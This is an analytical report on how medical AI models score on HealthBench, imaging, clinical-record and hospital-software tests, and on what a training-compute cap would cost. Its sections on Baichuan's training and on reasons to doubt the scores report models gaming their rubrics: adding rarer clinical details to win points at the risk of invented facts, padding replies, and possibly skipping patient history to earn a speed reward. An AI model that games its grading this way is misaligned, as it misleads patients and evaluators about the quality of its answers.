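The reply earns 10 + 5 + 3 − 8 = 10 points out of a possible 23, or 43%. Without the dose it would have earned 18 points, or 78%. The overall score is the average across conversations, and it can't go below zero.

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, so it is a reasonable substitute for a single physician in grading. But if GPT-4.1 regularly misses a kind of fault, no model's score would reflect that fault.

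The test has three other versions. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that models handled badly. HealthBench Consensus includes only criteria that at least two physicians confirmed, and these mostly concern basic matters such as sending a patient to hospital in an emergency. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, tests models on the kinds of requests that clinicians make.

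### Scores by training compute

The table combines scores OpenAI reported for its own models with scores Baichuan reported for Baichuan-M2, Baichuan-M3 and GPT-5.2. The remaining scores come from Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Overall*, a leaderboard that collects published results.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B after rubric training | 6.4 × 10^23 | 59.5 | – |
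| Qwen3-4B after rubric training | 8.5 × 10^23 | 52.9 | – |
| Baichuan-M2 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 60.1 | 34.7 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 65.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (general) | 4.7 × 10^24 | 50.0 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 5 × 10^24 | 57.6 | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (general) | undisclosed | 42.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o (general) | undisclosed | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | undisclosed | 52.0 | – |
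| o3 (general) | undisclosed | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | undisclosed | 63.3 | – |

Baichuan-M2 matched o3 overall and beat it by three points on the hard conversations. Its developers said at the time that only GPT-5 had also scored above 32 on these. Baichuan-M3 beat o3 by 13 points on the hard conversations. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about two points below o3 both overall and on the hard conversations.

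The results for the two smaller Qwen3 models matter most for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Their labels are the names of training methods from *ClinAlign* (2026), a study of teaching a model what clinicians prefer. Its researchers took real medical questions posted online and had a language model draft a rubric for each. Physicians revised these rubrics, and the researchers also derived reusable principles for writing new ones. Qwen3-4B scored 51.0 after training on the physician-revised rubrics and 51.1 after training on rubrics written from the principles. Adding more questions raised its score to 52.9, so the supply of physicians need not limit this kind of training.

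With the larger question set, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 59.5, 0.3 points below o3. Its pretraining used less than two-thirds of a 10^24 FLOP limit, so rubric training would have to be very large to push the total over it.

AntAngelMed may have done even better with about the same compute. MedAIBase's model card, *AntAngelMed*, ranks the model first among open models on HealthBench, with an especially large lead on the hard conversations. The text of the card doesn't give the scores. If MedAIBase included Baichuan-M2 in the comparison and tested it the way Baichuan did, AntAngelMed must have beaten Baichuan-M2's scores of 60.1 overall and 34.7 on the hard set. That would put a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP ahead of o3, but it's a lot to infer from the developers' own ranking.

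Medical training seems to help far more in conversation than on exams. Baichuan-M3 scored 15 points higher than Qwen3-235B, a general model of the same size and family as Baichuan-M3's base, although the two had done equally well or Qwen3-235B better on questions with checkable answers. Different versions and test settings could explain part of the gap. A larger effect in conversation still makes sense, because a general model may already contain the fact that a feverish newborn needs urgent care, and medical training can train it to state this first, ask about the temperature and leave out the dose.

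#### The basics and the details

GPT-4o scored 0.0 on the hard set because it lost at least as many points for faults as it earned, and scores can't go below zero. OpenAI reports that the same model scored 88.7% on HealthBench Consensus, compared with 92.8% for o3, 90.0% for gpt-oss-120b and 82.6% for gpt-oss-20b. o3-mini scored 91.1% on Consensus but only 37.8% overall.

Most of these models therefore did the most important things in most conversations, and their overall scores differ largely because some cover more of the remaining points. The exception is gpt-oss-20b, which failed 17% of the consensus criteria, more than twice as many as o3. For a patient, those failures probably matter more than a missing detail. Frontier models have also kept improving on the consensus criteria. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus* lists GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI offers to free users, at 94.7%.

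### How Baichuan trained its models to talk to patients

Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade each attempt, but a conversation has no answer key. Baichuan therefore built an artificial patient for the model to talk to and an automatic grader to judge what the model said.

#### The artificial patient

In *Baichuan-M2*, each simulated patient starts as a script with two parts. The medical part comes from real, anonymised records and gives the main complaint, the history of the illness and past conditions. The other part describes the patient's personality and social background. An outgoing patient asks about treatments, a reserved one accepts what the doctor says, and one who is short of money may refuse an expensive test.

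The team first found that large language models played these roles well but were too expensive to run throughout training. Smaller ones gave information the doctor hadn't asked for, contradicted their scripts or kept talking too long. The team solved this by splitting the job among three components. One writes the patient's replies in character, another checks them against the script, and a third decides when the consultation is over. This let a smaller model play the patient about as well as a large one.

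More realistic simulated patients were not always better for training. The Baichuan-M3 team stopped using patients who take the initiative, because they led consultations off course and made the results hard to reproduce. The team replaced them with patients who only answer questions. In three-quarters of training consultations, the model starts the conversation and must draw out the patient's history. In the rest, it picks up a conversation partway through, just after the patient has interrupted with a question, often an anxious one about how serious the illness is. The model must answer and then return to its own questions.

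#### The automatic grader

Baichuan's clinical experts set out what a good reply should achieve in areas such as diagnosis, questioning, treatment, empathy and ethics. Language models drafted criteria for sample cases, and the experts picked those that suited each case and gave them weights from −10 to 10. The team then used language models to expand this collection and trained a model on it to write a rubric for any new conversation.

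To check the rubric writer, the team compared its criteria with the experts' choices on 100 cases and reported 92.7% agreement. This measure is lenient because GPT-4.1, which made the comparison, counted two criteria as agreeing if they addressed the same aspect of care, even if they differed in substance. A criterion that rewards ordering the wrong follow-up test could therefore count as agreeing with one that rewards ordering the right test.

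For each message, the model writes several replies, and training favours those that score above the group's average. In *Baichuan-M3* the score for a reply is

reward = (points earned + total size of the penalties) / (highest possible points + total size of the penalties).

Under Baichuan's formula, the example reply about the feverish baby would get (10 + 8) / (23 + 8) = 0.58, or (18 + 8) / 31 = 0.84 without the dose. HealthBench gives the same replies 0.43 and 0.78. The scales differ, but for any one rubric both formulas rank replies in the same order, except that HealthBench raises negative scores to zero. Training a model to maximise Baichuan's reward is therefore very close to training it to maximise a HealthBench score, although the conversations and rubrics are different.

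#### Adding fact checks and separate stages

The team acknowledges that this training raised the risk of invented facts, because once Baichuan-M2 met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could earn a few more points. A rubric can reward a reply for mentioning a drug interaction without anyone checking whether the interaction exists.

For Baichuan-M3, the team therefore added the claim-by-claim fact checker. The team warns that the checker may treat two claims as the same when they differ slightly in dosage, because it reuses stored verdicts for claims with similar meanings. The team uses a separate method to filter out such errors during training.

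The developers also trained the specialist models and merged them in stages:

1. They gave the consultation specialist separate rewards for questioning the patient, choosing laboratory tests and making the diagnosis, so that a lucky diagnosis couldn't make up for poor questioning.
2. They had the specialists work through many cases and trained one model on the results. It learned only from words to which it gave a lower probability than the specialist had, which kept it from copying a single example too closely.
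3. They let the combined model practise on live cases. It received the rewards and was also drawn towards the specialists' behaviour. When specialists would have replied differently, the rewards helped it choose one approach instead of averaging them.

*Baichuan-M4* (2026) describes how the next model earns rewards for particular parts of a consultation, such as recognising a warning sign. It also earns a reward for finishing quickly, but only if the consultation passes a quality threshold. Without this threshold, the model could gain points by skipping part of the patient's history.

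### Whole consultations

HealthBench tests only one reply at a time, so Baichuan built ScanBench to test a complete first visit, much like the practical exams in which medical students examine actors who play patients. Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, 72.1 for laboratory tests and 74.4 for diagnosis. Baichuan reports that the model outscored both human experts and GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting in all three parts.

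Baichuan-M3 was rewarded separately for each of these three parts in training, so it had been trained on the exam format far more than GPT-5.2 had. In the simulated clinic that Hsu and colleagues used, which Baichuan didn't design, Baichuan-M3's rate of correct diagnoses was 12 points lower than that of the newer GPT-5.4. Both results could be accurate, because a model can ask the expected questions in the expected order and still interpret the answers less accurately.

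Baichuan-M4 leads on ScanBench and on a second version that covers follow-up visits. Its largest change from Baichuan-M3 was in remembering what a patient had mentioned earlier in a long conversation, where the score rose from 65.8 to 86.9. GPT-5.5 scored 81.7. Baichuan-M3 was therefore well behind general models at a skill that matters to anyone with a long medical history, even while it led on HealthBench.

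Baichuan reports that Baichuan-M4 beat GPT-5.5, the second-best model in its comparison, by 15.9 points on HealthBench Hard. It also reports a hallucination rate of 3.3% for Baichuan-M4, the lowest of the four models tested. Baichuan hasn't disclosed the model's size or base, so outsiders can't tell whether its training compute would fall under a cap.

### HealthBench Professional in late 2026

The newer test for clinicians' requests had more room for improvement. At its launch, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Most frontier models scored only slightly higher. By November 2026 the leading scores were above 60, including one from an open medical model.

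That model is LingSante-3.1-flash, which the Chinese company Ant Group released on November 23, according to Yicai's *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型 LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026). Ant's health app Afu, which has 150 million users, runs on a model from the same family. The 2026 scores below for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Ant's model card, as summarised in Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026).

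| Model or group | HealthBench Professional | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| LingSante-3.1-flash | 65.7 | Ant Group |
| GPT-6 Astra (general) | 64.2 | Ant Group |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general) | 61.2 | Ant Group |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | OpenAI |
| Ling-3.0-flash-Sante | 54.3 | an unofficial tracker |
| GPT-5.4 (general) | 48.1 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (general) | 47.0 | OpenAI |
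| Gemini 3.1 Pro (general) | 43.8 | OpenAI |
| Physicians | 43.7 | OpenAI |

*LingSante-3.1-flash*, the model card from Ant's open-model group, inclusionAI, describes a model with 560 billion parameters that uses 25 billion per token. Its training compute almost certainly exceeds the lower cap of 10^24 FLOP, because it would pass that after less than 7 trillion tokens, and Ant used over 20 trillion for an earlier base model. It is probably below the higher cap of 10^25 FLOP, because passing that would take about 67 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3.

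Ling-3.0-flash-Sante better indicates how well a model can do under a 10^24 compute cap. It is built on Ling-3.0-flash, according to inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante*, so it may well fit under that cap, but Ant hasn't disclosed the token count needed to confirm this. If the tracker's figure is right, the model scores about ten points below GPT-6 Astra and six above GPT-5.4. Moving from the higher cap to the lower one would then lower the score on this test by about 11 points, much more than the five-point gap between AntAngelMed and Baichuan-M3 on the specialist exam. The two Ling models also belong to different generations, so compute may explain only part of the difference.

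GPT-5.4 scored 10.9 points higher in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, with no change in the model named. A developer under a compute cap could presumably build a similar workspace. A gain this large also makes the rest of the table harder to interpret, because a difference of a few points between two models could come from their tools or instructions.

LingSante trails frontier models in other areas reported on the same model card. It scored 56.1 on a diagnostic test called InclusionMed-DxFiles, compared with 73.4 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.5 on MedQA, where the best score was 97.3. Ant had an incentive to choose favourable comparisons, so the 17-point gap in diagnosis is more convincing than LingSante's 1.5-point lead in conversation.

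### Reasons to doubt that the models are equal

#### Practising for the rubric

Qwen3-4B scored 52.9 on HealthBench after rubric training, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on MedXpertQA, an exam that tests specialist medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than twice as high as a similar 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Rubric training mostly taught Qwen3-4B to write the kind of reply that scores well on physicians' rubrics.

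This is legitimate, since *ClinAlign* trained on questions from the public, and a model that has learned to ask for missing details and point out warning signs has learned something useful. But physicians write a limited number of criteria into each rubric, so a reply that meets them all can get full marks even if it also contains a wrong claim that no criterion mentions. A larger model's additional knowledge may also earn no marks if no criterion covers it.

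OpenAI's models benefit from the same kind of practice. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 sample replies, and that their feedback is turned into rubrics and other criteria for measuring its models. Some of this work very likely influenced training too. OpenAI's lead over other general models may therefore come partly from familiarity with such criteria, and the fairest comparison for Baichuan-M3 is probably with OpenAI's models rather than Google's.

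#### Longer replies score higher

A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. In the feverish baby example, one more sentence asking for the temperature would have earned five points, and no criterion penalised length. OpenAI now also reports scores corrected for this effect, at a rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters. With this correction, a model whose replies average 2,000 characters more than another's loses 5.9 points (4 × 1.47) relative to it.

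The correction affects how to read the main HealthBench scores. LLMReference's *HealthBench* leaderboard lists a version of GPT-5.6 with a raw score of 55.6, below both gpt-oss-120b's score and o3's from a year earlier. Its replies average only 1,764 characters, and the correction raises its score to 57.0, the highest adjusted score on that page. GPT-5.6 is a much stronger model than o3, so OpenAI probably trained it to be brief and accepted a lower raw score.

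If the same rate applies to all versions of the test, it is easy to work out how much extra text would explain each lead:

- LingSante's 1.54-point lead over GPT-6 Astra disappears if its replies average about 520 characters more, roughly a short paragraph, and Ant's figures are uncorrected.
- Baichuan-M3's 1.8-point lead over GPT-5.2 disappears at about 610 characters.
- Baichuan-M3's 9.5-point lead over GPT-5.6's raw score would take about 3,200 characters, for an average reply of around 5,000 characters or 800 words.

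The first two leads are too small to mean much without knowing how long the replies were. The third is harder to explain away, since few people write 800-word answers to health questions, though a chatbot might. Baichuan-M4's training cut the model's private reasoning to a sixth of its former length but deliberately did not shorten its replies to users, so it did not remove the advantage of longer replies.

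Length may also explain part of the models' lead over doctors, who tend to write briefly. To address this, OpenAI asked physicians to judge the replies directly. One group wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians on every criterion and found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs, in its answers. Automatic grading alone therefore doesn't explain the models' lead. But physicians may also prefer fuller answers, and the study didn't include any of the smaller medical models.

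#### Who ran the tests

Most of the scores in this comparison come from companies testing their own products. Public leaderboards add less independent evidence than they appear to. Wizwand lists Baichuan-M2 at 60.1 and o3 at 59.8, the exact figures Baichuan and OpenAI published, so these are almost certainly copies, not new tests. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard* leaderboard ranks Meta's Muse Spark first at 42.8, below Baichuan-M3's 44.4, because it tracks only six models and Baichuan-M3 is not one of them.

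Test settings may also have favoured Baichuan-M4 over GPT-5.5 on HealthBench. Baichuan says Baichuan-M4 can search more than 40 million medical publications and hand work to additional agents, but doesn't say whether it used these features in the test. If it did, and GPT-5.5 had no similar help, the 15.9-point lead doesn't show how the models compare on their own. GPT-5.4's gain from the clinicians' workspace shows that extra tools and instructions could account for most of a lead that size.

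Independent results are fewer and more mixed. In Warner and colleagues' open-ended tests, Baichuan-M3 scored well above Gemini 3 Pro but below GPT-5.2, although Baichuan had reported that its model beat GPT-5.2. These results support the broader finding because Baichuan had no part in running the tests.

*MLB* (2026) tested ten models on cases that 300 licensed physicians helped prepare, using a grader trained on experts' judgements. Baichuan-M2, a small model, scored 90.6% on safety, which the researchers call exceptional for its size and attribute to targeted training. The general model Kimi-K2-Instruct had the highest overall score, 77.3%, but scored only 61.3% on tasks that involve serving patients.

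Faisal (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model*, found only one outside score for LingSante so far, 23.3% on Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long medical documents. Without other models' results on that test, we can't tell whether LingSante is behind, or by how much. Artificial Analysis leaves HealthBench out of its healthcare index and gives 15% of the weight to long documents and 25% to extended office work. Claude Opus 5.5 leads that index with a score of 58, although Ant's figures put it more than four points behind LingSante on HealthBench Professional.

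## How well do they read images and patient records, and use hospital software?

A small medical model can beat frontier models at reading some medical images, such as tissue slides and photographs of the retina, mainly because its developer had the right images to train it on. Frontier models do better on skin photographs and on image questions that require specialist knowledge. Frontier models also make about half as many mistakes as the best small models when answering questions about a patient's file. A medical model probably trained with less than 10^24 FLOP now completes most tasks in a test that uses simulated hospital software. Predicting what will happen to a patient takes even less compute, provided the developer has enough records.

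### How MedGemma reads an image

Language models process tokens, so a separate network called an image encoder first turns each picture into tokens. Gemma 3's encoder has 400 million parameters, and Google had trained it on general pictures with captions. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google trained it further for MedGemma on 33 million medical images with text so that it would pick up subtle differences. Medical images made up 2% of this further training, and the rest was the encoder's original pictures, which helped preserve its general ability. Google then retrained the language model to work with the changed encoder.

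Besides the tissue patches, the medical collection included about 231,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, 199,000 retinal photographs and 51,000 skin photographs. CT scanners record a wider range of densities than an ordinary picture can show, so Google used one colour channel for bone and lung, another for soft tissue and a third for the brain.

MedGemma 1.5 also handles whole scans. Its encoder accepts only two-dimensional images, so the software feeds it up to 85 slices of a CT or MRI scan, or up to 126 patches of a tissue slide. If a scan has more than 85 slices, the software samples them at even intervals, so it could miss a small abnormality between the sampled slices. Google added about 283,000 CT studies, 168,000 MRI studies and 336,000 tissue slides to the training data. Even if every study and slide were the maximum length, one pass through them would process about 21 billion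 tokens and use about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is half a percent of the model's total training compute. For most developers, getting the scans would be much harder than paying for the compute.

### Where the small model wins

The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro and with Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size that took roughly eight times as much compute to train. The table's second column shows whether Google used material from the same source while developing MedGemma.

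| Test | Same source as training? | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B (general) | Gemini 3 Pro (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue patches, multiple choice | yes | 70.0 | 41.8 | 59.1 |
| Retinal photographs, grading diabetic eye disease | yes | 76.8 | 41.9 | 63.4 |
| Skin photographs, multiple choice | yes | 73.5 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | yes | 89.5 | 78.5 | 85.0 |
| Chest X-ray reports, overlap with the radiologist's | yes | 27.2 | – | 20.8 |
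| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | no | 48.2 | 33.5 | 51.2 |
| Chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 | no | 48.4 | 34.6 | 46.9 |
| MedXpertQA, version with images | no | 26.4 | 21.9 | 74.4 |

The three chest X-ray rows give F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's reported findings that are correct with the share of real findings it detects.

MedGemma probably leads on tissue and retinal images because it was trained on medical images. Compute can't explain the lead, because Qwen3 VL 4B was trained with more and scored 28 and 35 points lower. The retinal test was also easier for MedGemma because its training and test photographs both came from EyePACS, a screening system for diabetic eye disease. Google kept the test images out of training, but MedGemma had still learned from the same system's cameras and grading practices. It might perform worse at a clinic with different equipment.

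Google kept two of the X-ray collections out of development, so they are a fairer test. MedGemma trails Gemini by three points on one and leads by one and a half on the other, so the two models are about equal. It beats Qwen3 VL 4B by about 14 points on both. Training on data from one set of hospitals therefore helped MedGemma read X-rays from others, but not enough to put it ahead of a frontier model.

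Gemini leads by more than ten points on skin photographs, the exception among the tests with a shared source. Pictures of skin conditions are common on the web, so Gemini was probably trained on many of them. The test also covers 136 conditions, which favours a model with broad medical knowledge. Knowledge matters even more in MedXpertQA, where MedGemma trails by 48 points.

Some of MedGemma's leads are partly due to writing style. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 7.4 for X-ray reports, far below Gemini 3 Pro, although the two score similarly on most other image tests. This suggests that the measure is sensitive to how a report is worded. On whole tissue slides, MedGemma 1.5 scored 49.4 for overlap with the pathologist's wording, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.2. Google had trained MedGemma 1.5 with reinforcement learning that rewarded this kind of overlap, so the result mostly shows that the training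 worked.

Access to private images matters more than training compute for these tasks. A cap on compute would not stop hospitals from sharing images with developers, who could use them to train a model like MedGemma with far less compute than the cap allows. Google could presumably train Gemini on the same images, and that version might well outperform MedGemma. Patients would lose that possible improvement under a cap, but they would still have MedGemma's current abilities.

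#### Whole scans are hard for every model

On Google's own CT scans, MedGemma 1.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each right about 61% of the time. On MRI scans, MedGemma scored 64.7% and Gemini 55.5%. Half of the cases in these tests were positive, so guessing at random would score 50%, and none of these results is good enough for use in a clinic.

MedGemma seems to have a much larger lead on CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans that Google had not used in training. It scored 26.9 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.5. However, F1 depends heavily on how readily a model says yes. If one scan in five shows a condition, a program that always says yes is right 20% of the time and catches every case, so its score is

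F1 = 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33.

A model that says no too often can therefore score badly even if it can tell the scans apart.

*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) separates the two abilities using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random case with the condition higher than a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5. On CT-RATE scans, MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.707 and the general model Gemma 4 31B scored 0.732. MedGemma's medical training gave it no advantage over this larger model, which probably also took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

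MedGemma's ratings of how much patients had moved during MRI scans were more useful than its final answers. It was the best of five models at ranking the scans by movement, with an AUROC of 0.821, but it called 92.7% of them "severe". A hospital could correct this by using some of its own scans to choose a new cut-off. A new cut-off would not help with the brain tumour scans, because MedGemma's ratings of those were no better than chance. It gave the same answer for 99.8% of them.

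### Have newer frontier models caught up?

Google released MedGemma 1.5 in January 2026 (Golden and Mahvar, 2026, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*). Later that year, *Sage-Med* compared newer frontier models with Sage-Med-Preview, a medical model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Sage-Med-Preview has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, so its training would pass 10^24 FLOP only after more than 55 trillion tokens. The medical stages before reinforcement learning used about 134 million records, which would have to average more than 40,000 tokens each to use up the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for later training.

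| Kind of test | Sage-Med-Preview | GPT-6.2 Sol (general) |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about images (5 tests) | 80.1 | 76.8 |
| Questions about several images at once | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| Changes between two chest X-rays | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Unpublished tests from 14 hospitals and institutions (13 tests) | 57.7 | 51.2 |
| College-level questions about medical figures (2 tests) | 69.5 | 86.2 |

A small model can still lead a late-2026 frontier model at identifying what is in an image, but it falls 17 points behind when the question also requires college-level knowledge. On 15 tests that each cover a single type of image or part of the body, Sage-Med-Preview averaged 59.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 53.0%. The paper reports no lead over GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon on these tests, which suggests that those three scored higher.

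The laboratory tested its own model, and training and test data from the same sources may again have raised the scores. It gathered training data from more than 200 public datasets and more than 100 private collections. On one liver ultrasound test, its model scored 99.8% and a rival medical model scored 72.8%. Training images that closely resemble the test images are a likely explanation for a score so near perfect. Some of the unpublished hospital tests may also overlap with the private collections.

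Increasing model size improves image understanding less than text reasoning. Across ten model families, the largest model beat the smallest by 12.4 points on text reasoning but by only 4.3 on image understanding. Letting models reason before answering barely improved perception. A cap on training compute should therefore harm image reading less than it harms reasoning.

Medical training doesn't guarantee good results. The 22 medical models in the comparison scored lower on average than the 29 general ones on 43 of 45 tests. Training for a specific skill seems to work better. After Google added reinforcement learning on about 40,000 X-rays with the structures marked, MedGemma's score for locating structures on a chest X-ray rose from 3.1 to 38.0. Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.1.

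### Questions about a patient's record

Google also tested whether models can find information in patients' files. EHRQA contains questions about the records of invented patients. EHRNoteQA has 962 multiple-choice questions about real discharge summaries, the documents that hospitals write when a patient leaves. In a third group of tests, the model turns pages of laboratory reports into structured data, including each test's name, result and unit. The last row of the table shows the average result across four collections of these reports.

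| Test | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B (general) | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B (general) | Gemini 3 Pro (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRQA | 89.6 | 87.3 | 90.5 | – | 95.2 |
| EHRNoteQA | 80.4 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 95.0 |
| Laboratory reports | 77.8 | – | 54.0 | 77.0 | 88.5 |

The small MedGemma model's EHRQA score rose by 22 points between versions, but Google had added nearly 10,000 EHRQA questions to its training data. On EHRNoteQA, which it had not been trained on, it gained only one point. Qwen3 VL 4B, whose training compute is estimated at below 10^24 FLOP, scored ten points higher than MedGemma 1.5 on EHRNoteQA and matched MedGemma 27B. At 27 billion parameters, medical training added less than half a point.

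Gemini 3 Pro answers about 95% of EHRNoteQA questions correctly, and the best small models answer 90% or 91%. The gap is much smaller here than on MedXpertQA, as it is on other tests that supply the text containing the answer. The original GPT-4 had already scored between 95% and 97% on EHRNoteQA in 2024, so frontier models have had little room to improve since.

Small models have more trouble with laboratory reports. MedGemma 1.5 improved greatly on the three collections it had trained on, but not at all on the fourth, which contains only 14 images. On the largest collection, it scored 71 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90. On one collection, MedGemma 27B scored 5 and its base model scored 52. The 27B model probably failed to produce the required format, since it reads discharge summaries so well that it should be able to find a test result.

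### Real clinical text

*BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, covers a much wider range of work. Its 87 tasks use hospital records, case reports and medical consultations in nine languages, and its leaderboard had 107 models by April 2026. The table groups the tasks roughly by what the model has to produce.

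| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Choosing a label (35 tasks) | Extracting details (42 tasks) | Writing text (10 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | undisclosed, probably below 10^25 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | undisclosed, probably below 10^24 | 60.2 | 36.4 | 23.7 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 59.5 | 36.1 | 24.9 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, later version | 6.4 × 10^23 | 59.7 | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 |
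| Qwen3-235B | 4.7 × 10^24 | 59.1 | 31.4 | 23.2 | 41.6 |

The models' ranking has little to do with training compute. DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3 model do about equally well at choosing labels and writing text, despite a sixfold difference in compute. DeepSeek-R1 is five points better at extracting details, such as the drugs and doses in a note, but Qwen3-235B is almost as weak at this as the small Qwen3 model. The weakness therefore seems to come from how Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family. The original version of Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 40.9, less than a point below Qwen3-235B, which was trained with about seven times as much compute.

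Gemma 4 31B leads the BRIDGE leaderboard, ahead of the highest-ranked proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (44.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so BRIDGE doesn't measure how far the open models trail today's frontier. The highest-ranked medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, came 15th. MedGemma, Baichuan-M2 and Meditron ranked below the top 16, and all averaged below 41.

On some tasks, all the leading models score poorly. GPT-4o did best of the top 15 at assigning procedure codes to Spanish case reports, but scored only 4.8%. Hospitals could probably get better results by giving the model a list of codes to search. Scores for predicting whether a patient would die ranged from 33% to 87%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 38%. General language models aren't trained to estimate such risks, and some may predict death far too often.

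### Working in hospital software

Looking up a patient's history or ordering a test takes several steps, and a model has to use the result of each step to choose the next. Some earlier medical models, including the smallest MedGemma and Baichuan-M3, were poor at this.

Google released MedGemma 2 in December 2026 for use on servers and offline devices (Mohta and Golden, *Introducing MedGemma 2*, 2026). The larger version has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion per token, according to Faisal's *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (2026). Its training would exceed 10^24 FLOP only if Google used more than about 44 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used for Gemma 3 27B. The smaller version runs on phones and scored 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for MedGemma 1.5, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026).

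MedGemma 2 looks up facts about a patient by writing database queries. The hospital's software runs each query and returns the result, which the model can use to answer or to write another query. The model can also write code that calculates a clinical score, and cite passages from research papers or the hospital's own guidelines.

On MedAgentBench, a test of using hospital software, the larger MedGemma 2 completed 86.3% of tasks, while its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 4 26B, completed 81.3%. Medical training therefore reduced failures by about a quarter. Google reported these figures itself and didn't include a frontier model in the comparison, so the size of the gap with frontier models is unknown.

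Even a small gap in completion rates would matter over a working day. If failures are independent, a model that completes 86.3% of tasks would get five in a row right 48% of the time (0.863^5), compared with 77% for a model that completes 95%. Hospital staff would need to check both models' work, but they would find many more errors with the first.

#### Where small models probably lose the most

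Artificial Analysis's healthcare index gives 40% of its weight to multi-step work, either extended office work or the use of software tools. Sample tasks include turning a doctor's dictated notes into a structured record and reconstructing a patient's treatment from several hundred pages. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a score of 58, which leaves a lot of room to improve, and the lower-tier Claude Sonnet 5.5 is close behind at 54.

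A small open model may lose the most points on knowledge of health facts, because it makes up another 25% of the index. On the company's first test of factual knowledge, gpt-oss-120b was about 23 points less accurate than the leading models. If the gap in health were the same, gpt-oss-120b would lose about six points on the index. Newer frontier models have far more factual knowledge, so the loss could be larger today.

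There is less evidence about how small models compare on the long tasks. In *Sage-Med*, 68 models that read images averaged 69% on tests of text understanding but 32% on three tests of multi-step clinical work. All kinds of model struggle with this work, so hospitals would probably benefit most if frontier models improved at it.

### Predicting what will happen to a patient

Some useful medical models read sequences of coded events instead of text. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from Epic, an American maker of hospital records software. The researchers trained Comet on the records of 118 million patients, with names and other identifying details removed. Each record is a sequence of events such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a test result or the passage of time, and the models learn to predict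 the next event.

Comet estimates a risk by simulating many possible continuations of a patient's record. If the patient returns to hospital within 30 days in 9 out of 60 simulations, the estimated risk is 15%. Comet can use the same simulations to estimate other outcomes, such as how many clinic visits the patient will need.

The largest version, Comet-L, has 1 billion parameters and trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

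6 × (1 × 10^9) × (1.7 × 10^12) = 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

Waxler and colleagues report 14 billion teraFLOP, or 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which is a larger share of the total in a small model that reads long records. By the higher figure, Comet-L used about a seventieth of a 10^24 cap and less than a seven-hundredth of a 10^25 cap, but a run of that size would still have needed permission under MIRI's draft.

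The team tested Comet on 78 tasks against conventional statistical models and small neural networks, each trained for a single task. Comet-L predicted which of 10,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model. It also did better on four of five tests that involved predicting whether a chronic illness would suddenly get worse, and on most complications of diabetes. It did worse than the specialised models at predicting heart attacks, strokes and related diagnoses in patients with high cholesterol, and the team doesn't know why.

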